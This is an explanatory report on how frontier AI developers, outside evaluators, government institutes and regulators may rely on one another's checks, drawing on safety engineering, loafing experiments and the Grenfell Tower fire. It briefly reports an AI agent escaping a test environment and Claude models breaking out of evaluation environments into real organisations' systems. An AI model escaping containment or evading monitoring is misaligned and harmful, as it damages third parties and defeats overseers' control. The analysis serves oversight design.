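# Mutual deference among AI developers, third-party evaluators and regulators

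## Who checks frontier AI, and what mutual deference means

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models and the products that run on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. The same model can write software, help with a cyberattack or answer questions about dangerous biology, so developers and governments want to know what it can do before many people use it. Several kinds of organisation now test models or review how developers manage the risks. The developer's own staff start, followed by independent organisations, state institutes and regulators, with very different access and powers.

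More checkers should make AI safer, but they may also rely on one another. A developer may expect outside testers to catch what it misses. The testers may assume that the developer covered whatever they had no time for, and a regulator may be reassured by both. In this pattern, called mutual deference, many people examine the model but nobody takes responsibility for a particular danger. Whether it occurs in frontier AI is an empirical question, and answering it requires a definition that separates mutual deference from an ordinary division of labour.

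### The four kinds of checker

A developer's internal safety team tests its models and advises on release. The team can examine the models more closely than anyone else, but it works for the company whose product it judges. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet launch dates.

Third-party evaluators, such as METR in the United States and Apollo Research in Britain, are separate from both the developer and the government. Most outside assessments still use only public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When a developer gives evaluators more access, it does so under a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence the work's timing, scope (the questions, systems and period it covers) and publication.

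A government AI institute is a state body that tests models but has no power to block them or punish their developers. The best-known is the UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science and technology ministry. No law compels companies to share models with it, so it depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed. The institute does not want to become a regulator, at least for now, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any attempt to mandate requirements. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives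 $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. CAISSI had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

A regulator can enforce legal duties. For general-purpose models, the clearest case is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers under the EU's AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that evaluates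 the most capable models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026).

The four differ most in what they are allowed to decide. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. They find that different parties hold these and that no structure connects them.

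| Checker | What it can see | What it may decide | Whom it answers to | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Models, training, safeguards and use inside the company | Its tests and its advice; leadership decides on release | The developer's management | Leadership decides without a warning, and outsiders lose their main source of evidence |
| Third-party evaluator | Public products, plus whatever a contract opens | Its own findings; it can warn but not stop | Its own board and funders, and the terms of its contract | The release goes ahead |
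| Government AI institute | Models that developers agree to share | Its own findings and advice | A ministry or department | The release goes ahead, and ministers lack a technical view of their own |
| Regulator | Documents, and models on request, with legal force | Information requests, evaluations, corrective measures, fines | Political superiors, parliament and courts | Legal duties stand, but nobody enforces them |

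The table leaves out the developer's leadership, which decides whether to release a model. None of the three outside checkers has to approve a model before release, so silence from any of them has much the same effect as consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues use "control" to mean that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, and that they must answer for failing to do so. This is a stronger requirement than a warning, an audit or a published report.

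### An accident model with several controllers

Safety engineers dealt with shared responsibility long before AI. The accident model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides a vocabulary for it. Older models describe an accident as a chain of events that usually includes a broken part or a human error. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) describes an accident as inadequate control. A system can leave its safe limits even if every part works as designed, and the investigator asks why those responsible for keeping it within those limits failed to do so.

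In this model, a controller is any person, organisation or device with such a job. It needs a goal (here, a safety limit to enforce), a way to act on the process, feedback about what the process is doing, and a picture of the process that it uses to choose its next action. Leveson calls this picture a process model. A thermostat's process model contains little more than the current temperature and the target. The head of an oil company needs a much larger one, which covers the state of safety across all the refineries.

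Accidents often happen when operators' picture of a process no longer matches the process itself. Feedback is supposed to prevent this, but a control system can work only as well as the channel that measures the process. In the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved, but the signal showed only that power had reached the valve. News that an outside organisation has tested a model can mislead in the same way if readers take it to mean that the model passed.

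When several controllers share a system, each has to understand what the others are doing, and can be wrong about that too. The United States lost a Milstar satellite and the rocket carrying it because of a typing error on a tape that loaded data into the flight computer. None of the several groups responsible for testing and assurance tested the software with the actual tape, and each thought another group was doing it.

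Leveson draws here on the French psychologist Jacques Leplat, who suggested that accidents are most likely in overlap areas and boundary areas. In an overlap area, several controllers act on the same object or must cooperate to achieve one function. A boundary area lies between processes that different controllers run separately. Leplat gives the example of an iron and steel plant that had frequent accidents at the boundary between its blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the furnace stopped working, and it stayed broken because each department waited for the other to fix it. Faverge connected such trouble with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager, because more levels make communication harder.

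Leplat cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of joint activity, though these were only a small percentage of all activity areas. The figure is a good reason to examine shared control closely, but it is weak evidence about why shared control fails, because these areas may also be more dangerous for other reasons, such as having more going on in them.

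Leveson's cases show two kinds of failure. In the first, controllers work against each other. Two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002 after the onboard collision-avoidance system and the ground controller gave conflicting advice, and one crew followed the system while the other followed the controller. In the second, controllers leave something undone. US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. A surveillance officer thought she was responsible for tracking aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area north of it thought she was covering his area too. Mutual deference resembles the helicopter case. Conflicting verdicts from two AI evaluators would be a different problem, and arguably a preferable one, because the disagreement would at least be visible.

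Leveson's remedy is to identify the safety limits for the whole system first, then divide the responsibility for enforcing them among particular groups. She insists only that responsibility be distributed appropriately, which need not involve government regulation.

### The control structure around a frontier model

Researchers have begun to apply STAMP to AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) models AI governance as a hierarchy of controllers. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues use STAMP to trace how people might lose control of an AI system, but they work with a simple control loop and leave systems without a single controller for later. The arrangement around a frontier model has no single controller, so what follows extends STAMP by analogy. The evidence behind Leveson's account of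 coordination comes from steelworks, aircraft and rockets.

The model is at the bottom of the structure, whether in training, under test or in use. The developer's engineers and internal safety team are directly above it. They can change or restrict the model, and they receive feedback from tests and logs. The company's leadership, one level up, adopts the safety framework (the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold), assigns staff and time, and decides on release. The regulator is above the leadership and acts through requests, orders and fines. Third-party evaluators and government institutes are outside this hierarchy. They provide findings to those within it but have no authority over them.

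Much of the feedback in this structure comes from or through the developer. Evaluators and institutes see what the developer agrees to show them, and the regulator works largely from documents the developer wrote, unless it uses its power to evaluate a model itself. After an AI agent escaped from a test environment in July 2026, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that Brussels had learned of it "from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported.

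Communication channels between the outside checkers are even weaker. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal about evaluators who work inside a developer with employee-like access, recommends that serious unresolved concerns go to the developer's board or another oversight body and, if that fails, to a government body named in advance in the assessment agreement. The need for this recommendation suggests that evaluators have no established place to take a warning that goes unanswered. Faverge's point about distance also applies more strongly here than in the steel plant, where the two departments shared a manager somewhere up the hierarchy, because an American evaluator, a British institute and a European regulator have no common manager.

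Frontier AI has examples of both of Leplat's areas. A model's skill at cyberattacks is an overlap area, since a developer, its outside evaluators and more than one government may all test for it. The computer environment in which an evaluator runs a developer's model is a boundary area. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts in 2026 and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a third-party evaluation environment and broken into the systems of real organisations. One party supplied the model and another the environment, and containing the model fell on the boundary between their responsibilities. This alone does not show that either party was relying on the other.

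### What mutual deference is, and what it is not

Mutual deference occurs when each of several checkers does less, or decides less, because it counts on the others. A checker does less when it runs fewer or shallower tests. It decides less when it runs the tests and passes on the results but leaves someone else to conclude whether the model is safe enough. Neither requires bad faith or an agreement; the groups on the Milstar project could all have been sincere. One-way deference is much less dangerous, because if an evaluator relies on a developer who tests as though no evaluator existed, the developer is still doing the testing.

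Three other situations look similar from outside, and each calls for a different remedy.

No checker can redo everyone else's work, and it would be wasteful to try. Reliance is justified when a party uses another's work after checking that it was competent, covered the question and can be trusted. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of frontier developers, which show how far this checking went. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, they use more non-public information and depend less on the company's statements. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception, but the methods for the top two levels do not exist yet. Even a low-level audit can support justified reliance if its readers learn what the auditor took for granted. Brundage and colleagues also want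 findings to state the conditions under which they are valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. In mutual deference, parties rely on each other's work without checking it. On the Milstar project, a request to see the results of the supposed test would have exposed the gap.

Sometimes a danger goes unexamined because no party has the power, access or staff to examine it. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not supervise compliance until a year later. If something went unexamined in that year, it was because the office lacked the authority, not because it was leaving the work to others. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary, classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and determines which models meet it.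 The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside body validates the result. Without a second checker, the first has no one to defer to. Mutual deference can be fixed by settling which existing checker does what, but a missing check has to be created.

**Capture** occurs when the checked party, or someone acting in its interest, gains a hold over the checker through money, access, careers or political pressure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to encourage independent outside assessment without capture or dependency as an unsolved problem. Critics of CAISSI object that its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House. They worry that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, ABC News reported. This would differ from mutual deference,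 in which checkers defer to each other, because a captured checker would go easy on the developer even if no one else were checking, while a deferring checker would work harder if it were alone.

In frontier AI this last distinction is less clear than it sounds, because the developer is being examined and its internal safety team is also one of the checkers. An evaluator may accept the developer's own test results because it trusts the team's competence, or because it fears losing access next time. The two cases differ only in the evaluator's reason, which seldom appears in published reports.

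*No One to Blame* (2026) describes a related problem, in which accountability weakens when several roles, teams or levels share it, until no single actor can answer for a harmful outcome. Mutual deference concerns who checks before harm occurs, and either problem could occur without the other. For example, a company might name a responsible executive for every release, and that executive might still assume that an outside evaluator had tested something it had never examined.

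### What would show that it is happening

The charge of mutual deference is true of a particular question, such as whether a model can evade its developer's monitoring, when three things hold:

1. A party does less on that question, or decides less, than it would if it were the only checker.
2. It does so because of the other checkers.
3. No one covers the difference.

The test has to be applied to each question separately, because an overall verdict on a developer could hide differences between questions. A developer could, for example, defer to a government institute on cyberattacks while taking full charge of biological risks.

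Evidence that a party does less than it would alone is the hardest to get, because it requires a comparison with a world without the other checkers. A thin evaluation is not enough, since the party might have run an equally thin one alone. Changes over time are better evidence. Interruptions such as the 17 days in autumn 2026 when the British institute lost its early access could help. If developers widened their own tests in that period and cut them back afterwards, this would suggest that they had been doing less because of the institute. If nothing changed, either they had not been relying on the institute or they could not adjust so quickly.

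A party may do less because it defers to another's check, or because it has a deadline, a small budget, too few staff or no access. A unit of 36 people will leave a great deal unexamined whatever anyone else does. The best evidence of deference would be a record, made at the time, in which a party gives another's check as its reason for leaving something out or not reaching a conclusion.

In principle, the easiest part to investigate is whether anyone covers the difference, because one can ask each party whether it examined a given question. The answer also determines whether the deference does any harm. If two checkers each drop half of their work but each covers what the other dropped, the result is a sensible division of labour, even if nobody planned it.

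Leplat's example of the broken signal comes close to fully demonstrating mutual deference. Each department waited for the other to repair the signal, and it stayed broken. It is easy to infer, though not shown directly, that either department would have repaired it if solely responsible. Evidence this clear is rare in frontier AI, but some checkers have made statements limiting their own role. The UK institute has called itself a "secondary check", and METR says that it is not an auditor. Such statements are a warning sign unless another party has accepted the primary role, in which case they are harmless.

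## Why adding a checker can make every checker less careful

Mutual deference can begin when a checker learns that someone else will examine the same thing. Its own effort now matters less, because the other checker may find the same flaws. So it works less hard, or it works as hard on a narrower question and leaves the rest. The other checker reasons the same way and also cuts back. Neither can see that the other has done so, since a finished check looks much the same from outside whether it took two days or ten. Each therefore keeps relying on the other to be as thorough as if it were the only checker.

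Psychologists call the loss of effort in groups social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews research in which people clapped more quietly and pulled a rope less hard in a group than alone. In their review of the field, Karau and Williams (1993) explain that people work at a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to produce a result they value. Loafing is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner is good at the task, and when the contributions duplicate each other. A redundant safety check can easily have all three features.

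Working with others can also raise effort. People often do simple, well-practised tasks better when others are present. They may compete if everyone can see individual results, and some work harder to make up for a weak partner. Whether a second checker is worth having therefore depends on how much it adds compared with how much effort is lost.

### How much slack cancels the gain

For illustration, if each of n checkers independently catches a share p of the flaws, together they miss a share (1 − p)ⁿ.

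| Who checks | Calculation | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| One careful checker who catches 80% | 1 − 0.8 | 20% |
| Three independent checkers who each catch 70% | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 2.7% |
| The same three after each slackens to 40% | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 21.6% |
| Three diligent checkers (70%) who all read the same developer-supplied evidence, which hides 10% of flaws | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 | 12.4% |
| Three slack checkers (40%) who read that same evidence | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.216 | 29.4% |

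Three slack checkers do slightly worse than one careful one, but this result depends on the numbers chosen. The careful checker catches 80% of flaws, while each of the three would catch at most 70%. One of them working alone at that rate would miss 30% of the flaws, which is more than the three miss together even when they slacken. Each checker's rate would have to fall below about 33%, less than half the solo rate, before the group did worse than one of its members working alone. For a pair, the threshold is about 45%. Loafing therefore has to be severe before adding a checker lowers the share of flaws caught, though much milder loafing can remove most of the expected benefit.

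Adding checkers helps less when they all rely on the same evidence. A fourth diligent checker would reduce the misses only from 12.4% to 10.7%, and no number of further checkers could bring them below 10%. There is a similar limit if the checkers all narrow their questions in the same way. If three checkers leave out the same 30% of the possible dangers, they miss that 30% even when their work on everything else is perfect. Checkers can cover for each other's omissions only if those omissions differ, which is easy to assume where their responsibilities overlap.

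Group size also matters if each added person makes everyone else slightly less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan worked through a case in which each additional person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three are still more reliable than a single operator, but larger crews become less reliable and eventually do worse than one person working alone. For instance, if a lone operator catches 90% of failures and each addition lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points, two people together would catch 93.8%, three 93.6%, four 90.8% and five 83.2%.

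The formula covers only finding flaws. Even a flaw that every checker finds can remain if nobody decides what to do about it.

### Two people monitoring one machine

Psychologists in Berlin have run several experiments on how much people slacken when someone else is also checking, using a simulated control room of a chemical plant. In Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), 36 people, nearly all students, did three jobs at once. They calculated orders for chemicals, exchanged the coolant in two vessels, and watched an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. They had to click on two readings to verify a diagnosis fully. The experimenters told some participants that they alone were responsible for the monitoring. They introduced the others to a partner and explained that both would monitor the same system, that neither would get an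 alert when the other caught an error, and that only the pair's joint result would count.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of 144 diagnoses over 48 minutes, while people with a partner each checked about 85. A pair together checked 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner verified. If both partners had worked independently and as hard as the solo group, a pair would have checked about 137. Loafing therefore removed roughly half of the expected gain. The remaining gain, from 112 to 125, was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to establish whether it was real.

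People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less, so the pairs' early lead almost vanished after the first eight minutes. Yet the two groups reported similar motivation and rated their own performance similarly. People who loaf may not notice it, or may not admit it. Because the automation never failed in this experiment, the researchers measured only how often people checked, not what they missed.

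Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey found in 2007 that people cross-checked less when they believed a crewmate shared the monitoring. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey explain that this experiment could not show whether pairs beat individuals, because the solo participants were already close to the maximum. Cymek also cites the 2007 experiment for the opposite effect, social compensation, in which people work harder when their partner performs poorly. Loafing thus depends partly on what people believe about the other checker, and it can reverse if they learn that the other checker is weak.

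Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel's *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013) found that people checked less when they had a partner, but that expecting feedback on their own work reduced this effect. The study divided 46 people into three groups. One group monitored the plant alone, another worked with a partner, and the third worked with a partner after hearing that the experimenters would track each person's monitoring and report it back to them. People who had a partner but didn't expect feedback checked significantly less than both other groups and were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

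Cymek's two experiments for *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found that people can monitor automation less carefully when they share the task. Participants who shared it and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair together did no better than one person. Participants who shared it but expected individual feedback did about as well as those working alone, and their pairs found more failures than one person did.

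The pairs without feedback did worse than loafing alone would predict. By the formula above, two people who each find a quarter fewer failures than they would alone should still find more together than one person working alone, unless that person already finds nearly 90% of them. Either the lone monitors were that good, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments could not detect a modest gain. If partners did miss the same failures, reduced effort was only part of the problem, because two equally tired people looking at the same screen were not independent checkers to begin with.

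### When the second check helped

Results are better when people inspect one after the other and have nothing else to do. Cymek built a search task that resembles reading mammograms. Participants searched 320 grainy, blurred images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only one image in ten contained a target. Participants could sharpen only a small area at a time, which let the software record how much of each image they inspected and for how long.

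In Cymek's first experiment, with 60 people, some searched alone and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. Neither inspector saw the other's marks. Inspectors in teams didn't slack off, and searched for about as long as people working alone. Two of them together found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. Two people searching independently would have found about 64%, so the teams did at least as well as expected. They also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per session compared with 1.6 for one person.

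The second experiment, with 57 people, let the second inspector see marks that supposedly came from the first but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were perfect for three quarters of the session and then stopped, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, people working alone 7.6, and first inspectors 8.9. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. First inspectors knew that someone would see their marks, and they seem to have taken a little more care, enough to make up for the second inspectors' quicker look. In the final quarter, after the scripted marks had stopped, the combined results of first and second inspectors included 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for one person.

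Second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than first inspectors, 0.4 per session against 3.8. Cymek interprets this as second inspectors applying a more conservative standard before marking anything. That helps if false alarms cause serious problems, but a second checker who hesitates to add to a trusted colleague's findings may also leave out a correct one.

The reputation of the first checker matters in other studies that Cymek reviews. In one, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In another, experimenters told some inspectors of copper parts that a very experienced person had already checked the parts. These inspectors did as well as other second inspectors, apparently because they could see that the experienced person had found only 66% of the flaws.

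An almost perfect first checker can make the second less effective in a way that is hard to detect. In Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch's *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that an industrial robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot caught every defect in the first three quarters of the session and then missed five. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups took equally long and uncovered nearly the whole surface of the boards, so an audit of time or coverage would not have revealed the problem. The researchers suspect that students working after the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw.

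The evidence is weak, because the difference was only about one defect in five and the robot had not really inspected anything. The experiment also does not show that people would be better off without the robot. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a student who left those marks in place and found three more ended up with 94, while students working alone found about 80%. But students working with the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed, and the purpose of the second inspection was to find those.

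Evidence from real workplaces is more mixed than the search experiments suggest. In breast screening, two radiologists often read the same mammograms. Some studies that Cymek reviews found that double reading detects slightly more cancers than single reading, and others found no difference. In one, a high rate of false alarms outweighed the benefit of finding more cancers. Hiding the first radiologist's verdict from the second marginally improved detection but also slightly increased false alarms. None of these studies measured effort directly, so they cannot show whether loafing is why the gains are so small.

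Cymek cites interview studies of medication checks, where a second nurse may work out a patient's dose again. The studies describe a risk that staff feel less responsible, neglect the second check when time is short, or defer to a senior colleague. Interviews can establish that nurses recognise this problem, but they cannot measure how many wrong doses a second check stops.

Individual feedback is the best-supported explanation for why some pairs gain and others do not, because the Berlin researchers varied it within a single experiment and found that it reduced or eliminated loafing. Other explanations rest on comparisons between experiments. People in the control-room task were also solely responsible for two other jobs, while those in the search tasks had no other work, and Cymek suspects that a high workload encourages loafing. Seeing the results of a reliable first checker also seems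 to matter. In an earlier study of chemical quality control by Cymek and Manzey, second inspectors checked substantially less when they could see those results, but not when they couldn't, although teams found more defects than individuals in both cases.

A second check also adds more when a single check is poor. One person working alone found only 40% of the hidden letters, while a lone monitor in the control room checked 78% of the diagnoses. This favours redundancy for hard problems, provided the checkers know the problem is hard. If each believes the other has probably found everything, the second check won't bring the improvement it could.

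### Grenfell Tower

All of these experiments involve individuals who share one task. Organisations can rely on one another's documents in a similar way, and the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, is a well-documented case. In June 2017, a fire spread through the tower's new cladding and killed 72 people. The cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a combustible plastic. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, *Phase 2 Report* (2024), describes what the companies involved had assumed about the panels and about each other.

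Studio E, the architects, wrote the specification for the cladding. Harley Facades, a specialist subcontractor, had promoted the panels and later installed them. Harley's contract obliged it to ensure the materials were suitable, but it did not check. It assumed that someone, principally Studio E, had already confirmed that any product in the specification was suitable. Yet Mark Harris of Harley accepted that he had thought Studio E was relying on Harley to propose suitable materials. Neither company raised the question with the other. Both assumed the panels were safe because many other buildings had them.

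The same thing happened inside Harley. Ray Bailey, who was responsible for the company's competence, assumed that its technical manager, Daniel Anketell-Jones, had checked the products in the specification. Anketell-Jones said he had not considered the question. Kevin Lamb, who produced most of the drawings for the panels, did not think Harley was responsible for checking the products.

In April 2014 Arconic, the manufacturer, also sent Harley a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, which certifies construction products. The Board had certified only panels with one particular coating, and it noted that the certificate alone could not establish how a wall containing the panel would perform in a fire, which left that question to someone else. Nobody at Harley gave the certificate more than a cursory look. Bailey had read it in 2008 and did not reread it, and Lamb did not think that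 reading such certificates was part of his job.

The inquiry's facade expert thought a cladding contractor could reasonably rely on certificates of this kind, but expected its technical staff to read the details closely. That close reading separates justified reliance from deference. A careful reader would have seen that the certificate did not settle the question and asked Arconic for its test results. Even that might not have been enough, because the inquiry also found that manufacturers had misled the market about how their products behaved in fire. The checkers made little effort and relied on the same defective evidence, which are the two problems in the arithmetic.

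The main contractor, Rydon, and building control, the council's service for checking that work complied with the regulations, might also have caught the mistake. A Rydon manager admitted that he had relied significantly on Harley to check its own work before it went to building control, because Harley had designed the system (Inside Housing, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week eight*). Studio E's architect, Bruce Sounes, testified that he had understood building control to be "primarily responsible for confirming compliance" (Inside Housing, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap*). But the council's surveyor, John Hoban, had approved the cladding and insulation without reading their specifications in full (Inside Housing, *Grenfell building control inspector ‘fell below the standards of a competent surveyor’*).

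Hoban's omission may have been due to overwork rather than deference. After the council reorganised its building control department in 2013, each surveyor took on whatever work came from one part of the borough, however large or complicated it was.

The Grenfell evidence is strongest on the last of the three conditions for mutual deference. Neither Studio E nor Harley investigated how the panels would perform in a fire, and no later check made up for it. There is a good deal of testimony that people did less because they counted on others, but most of it comes from witnesses with an obvious reason to say so. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry also concluded that Harley knew more about the dangers than it was willing to admit.

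It is doubtful that Harley met the remaining condition, that a party would have done more as the only checker. Its staff knew little of the relevant guidance, and it had a commercial interest in a product that it had used often and could price with confidence. The inquiry attributed Harley's assumption that the panels were safe to complacency and incompetence. Harley might have approved the panels even if nobody else had been involved. The others' reliance on Harley was harmful because it let one incompetent judgement pass through several stages that should have been separate.

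### How far this carries over to AI

The experiments provide evidence of a tendency that AI evaluators may share. But the participants were mostly students who spent an hour or two on a task with a known right answer, while AI evaluators are professionals who publish under their organisations' names. Readers can therefore tell whose work they are reading, and in the laboratory people loaf less when others can tell whose work is whose.

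AI evaluators may not get the feedback that made the difference in Berlin. The experimenters knew where every letter E was and could score each person exactly. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a new frontier model, so an evaluator may learn that it missed something only after an incident, or never. Small teams facing a release date also work in conditions more like the busy control room than the quiet search task. Cymek suggests that loafing could be greater outside the laboratory, where people may feel less observed.

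More fundamentally, an organisation can do less without anyone in it losing motivation, which none of these experiments tested. Its managers may cut a budget because another body is testing the same model, or sign a contract that covers two risks and leaves out a third. The staff then work as hard as ever on the smaller task. Institutions that each choose what to examine probably defer more naturally by narrowing their question than by working less hard on it. The laboratory results make it plausible that an AI evaluator would check less carefully if it knew that others were checking, but they do not show how much less.

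Grenfell is closer in this respect, since it involved separate organisations with contracts, commercial interests and documents whose limits went unread. But an inquiry into a disaster can explain how a chain of reliance failed, not how many similar chains ended in safe buildings. Building control also had a formal role in the project, which ended with a completion certificate. Outside AI evaluators have no such role, so a developer has less reason to treat their silence as a final sign-off. On the other hand, the builders had regulations and published guidance to check the panels against, but still failed to check them. For many of the dangers evaluators look for in frontier models, there is much less agreement on what counts as safe enough.

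Direct evidence would not be especially hard to produce. Airport security systems already insert fake threats into X-ray images, because screeners overlook things they rarely see. A developer could give several evaluators a model with a planted flaw, tell only some of them that others were testing it too, and compare how much each group tested and how often it found the flaw.

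## Developers: what they do with outside evaluations

Harley Facades had a certificate that should have prompted questions about its cladding panels, but nobody there read it closely. Frontier developers also receive outside evaluations of their models. A developer may defer to the evaluator by testing less because it expects an evaluation, or it may ignore the evaluation by filing it away and carrying on as before. These are different faults and need different remedies. Telling them apart requires tracing what the company does with an evaluation.

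### From commission to release decision

An outsider usually cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the developer also largely controls who runs the tests, who pays and how the results are interpreted. Models that anyone can download are an exception. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement, but most of the others listed with it were partnerships with the developer.

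OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. It describes the work as open-ended, with evaluators applying their own methods to a particular capability. For GPT-5, the subjects included long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Testing an early version leaves time to fix the problems evaluators find, but the released model may behave differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) observes that evaluators also often get limited access, information and time.

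In 2025, Google DeepMind gave its outside testers similar freedom to choose their methods and paid them for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The testers gave the company their analyses and raw data. Its own experts then rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports before any of the testers' findings became public.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, outside experts may give the group an independent opinion on a proposed release. The framework does not require the group to wait for one.

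Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which sets out its overall case that its models are safe enough. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its own experts draft the report and ask colleagues to criticise it, and they "usually" ask trusted outsiders as well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, receive the draft with the internal feedback and any available external feedback. They make the final decision, then send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to govern the company. The policy does not require them to send the external feedback. They need the approval of the board and the trust only if their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

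A formal external review under this policy can easily come too late to affect the decision. The two executives approve the Risk Report before it goes to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later. Risk Reports also have their own schedule, and new models can come out between them.

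Most readers see evaluation results in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and developers helped to fund some of these evaluators.

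### What developers promise

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, developers promised to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". The phrase still appears in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, under which Risk Reports document the company's own tests and tests by external parties "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy on severe risks, provides for outside testing "when available and feasible". Under the newer legal framework, which commits the company to even less, OpenAI "may solicit" outside input and treats third-party evaluations as additional evidence to validate its other findings.

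When OpenAI published the legal framework, it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing version and gave a model the company's highest cybersecurity rating for the first time.

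These qualifications have a legitimate purpose, since few organisations can test for some of the dangers and a developer shouldn't have to promise a test that nobody competent can run. But the developer also judges whether a test is appropriate or feasible. If a system card contains no outside test of a particular danger, a reader cannot tell whether the developer failed to find an evaluator or never looked for one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly treat these policies as a way of holding companies to account. This makes the wording more important, because a regulator can hardly enforce a policy that says only what a developer "may" do.

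Anthropic's one firm promise is to complete a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each declare that the omissions are that serious. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review on its own initiative. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

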